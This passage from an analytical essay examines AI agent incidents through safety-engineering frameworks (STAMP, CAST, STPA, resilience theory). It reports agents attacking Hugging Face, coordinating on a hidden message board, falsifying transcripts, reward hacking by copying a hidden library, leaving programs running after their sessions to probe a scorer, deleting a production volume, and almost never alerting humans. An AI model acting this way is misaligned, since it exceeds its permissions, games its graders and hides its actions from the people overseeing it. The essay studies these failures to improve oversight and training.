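However, copies with slightly different histories may behave differently, as happened when one agent declined to touch Hugging Face while hundreds of others attacked it. Bellay and colleagues stress that a small change in a model's input can produce a large change in its output, which safety engineers regard as a worst case.

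A developer who runs many copies of a model may be hurt by both their variety and their similarity. Variety helps agents that search for a gap in the defenses, because only one has to find it. Reviewers built from the same model may all overlook the same mistake.

### What the controller believed

An investigator who uses CAST has to establish each controller's process model. This is easier in one respect when the controller is an agent, because an agent writes out its reasoning as it works, while a human controller such as a pilot usually leaves no comparable record. The agent's record can still be incomplete, and some agents falsified parts of their transcripts.

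Beliefs on the message board also passed from agent to agent. On 9 July the agent that had founded the board was running low on budget and handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more time. The notes included the false conclusion that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag. The newcomer took this as settled and went on to direct hundreds of other agents. An investigator who asked only what each agent believed would find the same error many times and might miss its common origin in one reading of a published paper.

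The agents could correct one another. When their environments began to reset without warning, they suspected memory faults, but dropped the idea once others reported resets without heavy memory use. The belief about the scorer was harder to test because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. Some agents nearing the end of their budgets left small programs to report on the scorer after their runs ended. The most successful one the researchers traced revealed only the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

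STAMP can accommodate this if the analyst draws the message board as a source of feedback that several controllers share. The practical obstacle is the volume of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credit in six days to have AI agents read them, which is feasible for studying beliefs after the fact but expensive for tracking them as they change.

### How training produces the behaviour

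An investigator who asks why the agents searched so hard will soon look at their training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The grader can reward only what it measures, so training reinforces reward hacking (scoring well in ways the designers did not intend) whenever it scores higher than honest work and nobody catches it.

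A simplified example shows how quickly it can grow. A model cheats in 1 per cent of its attempts at a difficult task. Honest attempts succeed 10 per cent of the time and cheating succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The share of rewarded attempts that involved cheating is then

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.083

If a cheat is nine times as likely to be rewarded as an honest attempt, and each round of training makes the model's next attempts resemble its rewarded ones, cheating rises from 1 per cent of attempts to 8, then 45, then 88 per cent. Real training moves in smaller steps, and developers look for cheating and remove it. But in this example a grader would have to catch eight cheats in nine to stop the share of cheats from growing. On an impossible task, every rewarded attempt is a cheat.

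OpenAI found cases of this kind when it reviewed the training of the models involved. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It found a flaw that let it reach where the original was stored, copied the original into its answer, and received a reward. Cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it was more mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of a project. OpenAI observes that developers sometimes want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate useful shortcuts from cheating.

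Persistence comes from training too. It helps with difficult work but is dangerous when a task has no permitted solution. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every task in such large runs can be solved as intended. Each faulty task that remains can reward an agent for probing its surroundings.

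OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool left notes in shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid for themselves. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone, and began to exchange answers. OpenAI thinks that this improvised communication generalised from using the tool and that training then reinforced it. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply.

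This is a plausible causal account, though OpenAI is the only source for it. The company searched millions of past attempts using methods it had improved after the incident, so it knew what it was looking for. A rising rate during training fits the claim that rewards caused the behaviour, but the retraining experiment METR has proposed would be better evidence. The Decoder reports that METR would also ask whether the behaviour emerged suddenly. This matters because a gradual rise gives staff time to notice.

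Other developers have also seen agents exceed their instructions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes the 44 cases collected for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Eighteen came from METR's own tests of models that companies had shared with it, 24 from public documents and two from companies that wished to stay anonymous. METR left out tests designed to provoke misconduct. In 25 cases an agent both exceeded its intended scope and took some step to hide what it was doing, and in five the concealment could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

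The collection is a poor basis for comparing companies or judging severity. METR's testers chose their 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI. This split may reflect the companies' openness more than their agents' behavior. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, graded the severity of every case, including seven from Anthropic's report on that model. The collection also doesn't trace any incident to a particular reward, so it doesn't test OpenAI's explanation.

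### People adapt too

A defender of the older methods can reply that none of this is new. The workers in Rasmussen's model look for easier ways to do their jobs, experienced operators know which alarms they can ignore, and Leveson built STAMP to include such people and the organisations that employ them. Bellay and colleagues make this argument for AI agents. They argue that engineers have long had ways to assure critical systems that contain independent, creative people. Those engineers treat human error as unavoidable but manageable, and they redesign the person's surroundings as well as retraining the person.

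Bellay and colleagues take a list of a dozen causes of human error and find a counterpart for each in an agent. Fatigue corresponds to a task that requires more context than the agent can process, and pressure corresponds to a preference for speed over accuracy. Some of these are weak analogies, but the remedies don't depend on them. One remedy is to narrow the interface so that an agent can make only requests that another program can check. Another is to examine the whole plan before the agent starts, because several harmless steps may add up to an attack.

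The reply works well for PocketOS. A new employee with the same token might have made the same guess about the same volume, and a narrower interface would have stopped either the employee or the agent. The reply is less convincing for OpenAI, because an employer doesn't hire 1,200 people with nearly the same habits on the same day, give hundreds of them impossible jobs, and leave them a channel that spreads one person's discovery to everyone within the hour. People usually adapt slowly enough that an organisation has weeks or years to notice.

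Security engineering offers another reply because it assumes an opponent who searches for ways around controls. Barrett and colleagues note that STPA applies equally well to security losses, and a variant called STPA-Sec exists for that purpose. For a coding agent, a security analysis would differ from a safety analysis mainly in its scenarios. A safety analyst might write that the agent deletes a volume because it misreads a label. A security analyst would add that the server refuses the deletion and the agent then looks for a different command with the same effect. This directly addresses an agent that varies its actions to get past controls, but someone still has to think of the second command. The analyst also has to accept the agent as a possible opponent inside the system, while most security diagrams put the opponent outside.

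### Drawing training as a control loop

The most interesting defence is that training is itself a control loop, so STAMP already covers it. The training team is the controller and the model is the process. The team acts by choosing tasks and rewards, and its feedback consists of scores and whatever it reads of the model's work. STPA's four kinds of unsafe action then apply to the command "reward this attempt":

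| Type | Unsafe control action | Sign of it at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | An agent that correctly reports an impossible task earns nothing | Agents had no safe way to leave such tasks |
| Given when it should not be | An agent earns a reward for breaking a limit | The copied software library |
| Too late or in the wrong order | The team corrects a reward after the model has learned from it | OpenAI identified some hacks only after the break-in |
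| Continued too long | The team goes on rewarding a type of task while probing increases | Probing rose during a run that contributed to the main model |

The table supports two of the CAST remedies, screening tasks and scoring how an agent carried them out. It also implies that the team should track probing during a run. These measures don't require a new accident model.

The difficulty lies in the controller's process model, which has to predict how the component will respond to a control action. A reactor operator knows roughly what adding cooling water will do. But when OpenAI's staff rewarded agents for collaborating through an approved tool, this contributed, according to the company, to agents leaving notes for strangers in a package store. Nobody could have predicted that from a diagram. An analyst can list "the model generalises the reward in an unforeseen way" as a loss scenario,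 but this mostly acknowledges that the analyst doesn't know what the model will do.

A control loop with good feedback can work without prediction, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast. A team could have measured the rise in probing during training and paused the run without understanding where the behaviour came from. Drawing the loop helps because it shows which measurement is missing. It helps less with behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. For example, OpenAI's searches became good at finding improvised message boards only after one had caused an incident.

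The diagram also becomes harder to draw as agents do more of the work of building their successors. Barrett and colleagues exclude systems that modify their own training from their framework. In these systems, the controlled process would help determine the controller's actions, and an analyst would need feedback that the model did not help produce.

### Strong, silent and wrong

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), by Sidney Dekker and David Woods, addresses a different weakness. Literal-minded automation can't tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in, so it may do something that would be right only in a different situation. It is "strong" if people have given it the authority to act, and "silent" if it gives them little sign of what it is doing. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of literal-minded machines in 1950, and Dekker and Woods think the danger has grown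 as people deploy more autonomous systems.

The PocketOS agent closely fits this description. Deleting a volume would have been reasonable in the staging environment the agent assumed it was in. The token gave it the power to delete the volume, and it told nobody before doing so.

The OpenAI agents fit less well. They were wrong about the scorer, but they often recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. They weren't silent either, since they exchanged tens of thousands of messages, though none with the people responsible for them. Mostly, they understood the situation fairly well and carried on anyway. Better displays and clearer labels would help with an agent like the one at PocketOS, but would do little to stop an agent that already knows it is crossing a boundary.

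*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) draws on a study by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes overruled the crew or hid another system's misbehaviour. Some compensated for a fault until the aircraft was harder to recover. Hidden connections could turn two supposedly separate backups into a single point of failure. Flight crews were central to resolving these problems, usually by changing which systems controlled what.

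### Do agents make a system more resilient?

Resilience researchers such as Hollnagel and Woods hold that complex systems work mainly because people keep adapting to conditions no designer foresaw. Woods wants researchers to study the many threatened outages that engineers handle well, along with the few that become disasters. Crane and the rental firms adapted in this way when they rebuilt their bookings by hand after the PocketOS deletion.

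If adaptation is why things go right, an adaptive agent might be an asset in an emergency. The July agents had some of the right skills, which would also be valued on an aircraft carrier. When one agent tried to force a reset and never reported back, others warned the board not to repeat the experiment. When the agent in charge of a shared file stopped responding, another agent tested its own copy, announced a countdown so that anyone could object, and only then replaced the file. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to obtain information for the rest.

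But the agents used these skills for one another and for their plan to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues' counts leave little sign of resilience on behalf of anyone else:

| What agents did | Number found |
|---|---|
| Took part in the message board | About 1,200 |
| Joined the attack on Hugging Face | About 700 |
| Declined to take part because the activity was malicious | 1 |
| Held back from one harmful step but continued the attack | 1 |
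| Vetoed an email to a dataset's owner | 1 |
| Considered telling a human | 3 to 6 |
| Told a human | 0 |

The three single cases are ones the researchers came across, so there may be others. The last two rows come from a search of all the transcripts, about 1,300, in which fewer than one agent in 200 considered raising the alarm. The table also leaves out the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board. Some of them may have noticed something odd and sensibly left it alone, but nobody has counted those.

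Even the existing restraints were fragile. The veto over the email worked because the agent that had asked for consent waited for an answer. Another agent announced a riskier plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Agents that saw no way to report a problem did not look for one, although they would spend days searching for access to the scorer.

Training probably explains part of that contrast, since it had rewarded the search for answers and, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, had never rewarded a warning. If so, having many agents could help the defenders, because only one has to raise an alarm. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of telling a person, the chance of at least one warning would be about 70 per cent. Agents on a shared board aren't independent, and one that has just joined an enthusiastic group may be less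 likely to report it, so a developer would do better to ask for warnings before agents can influence one another.

Researchers could test this without waiting for another break-in. They could plant signs of misconduct by other agents in a safe environment, give the agents under test a working way to reach a person, and vary whether training had ever rewarded them for using it. They would also have to count false alarms. If one run in 100 reported something harmless, a company with 50,000 runs a day would receive 500 false alarms, and the people reading them would soon tire of them, as people do when approving permission prompts.
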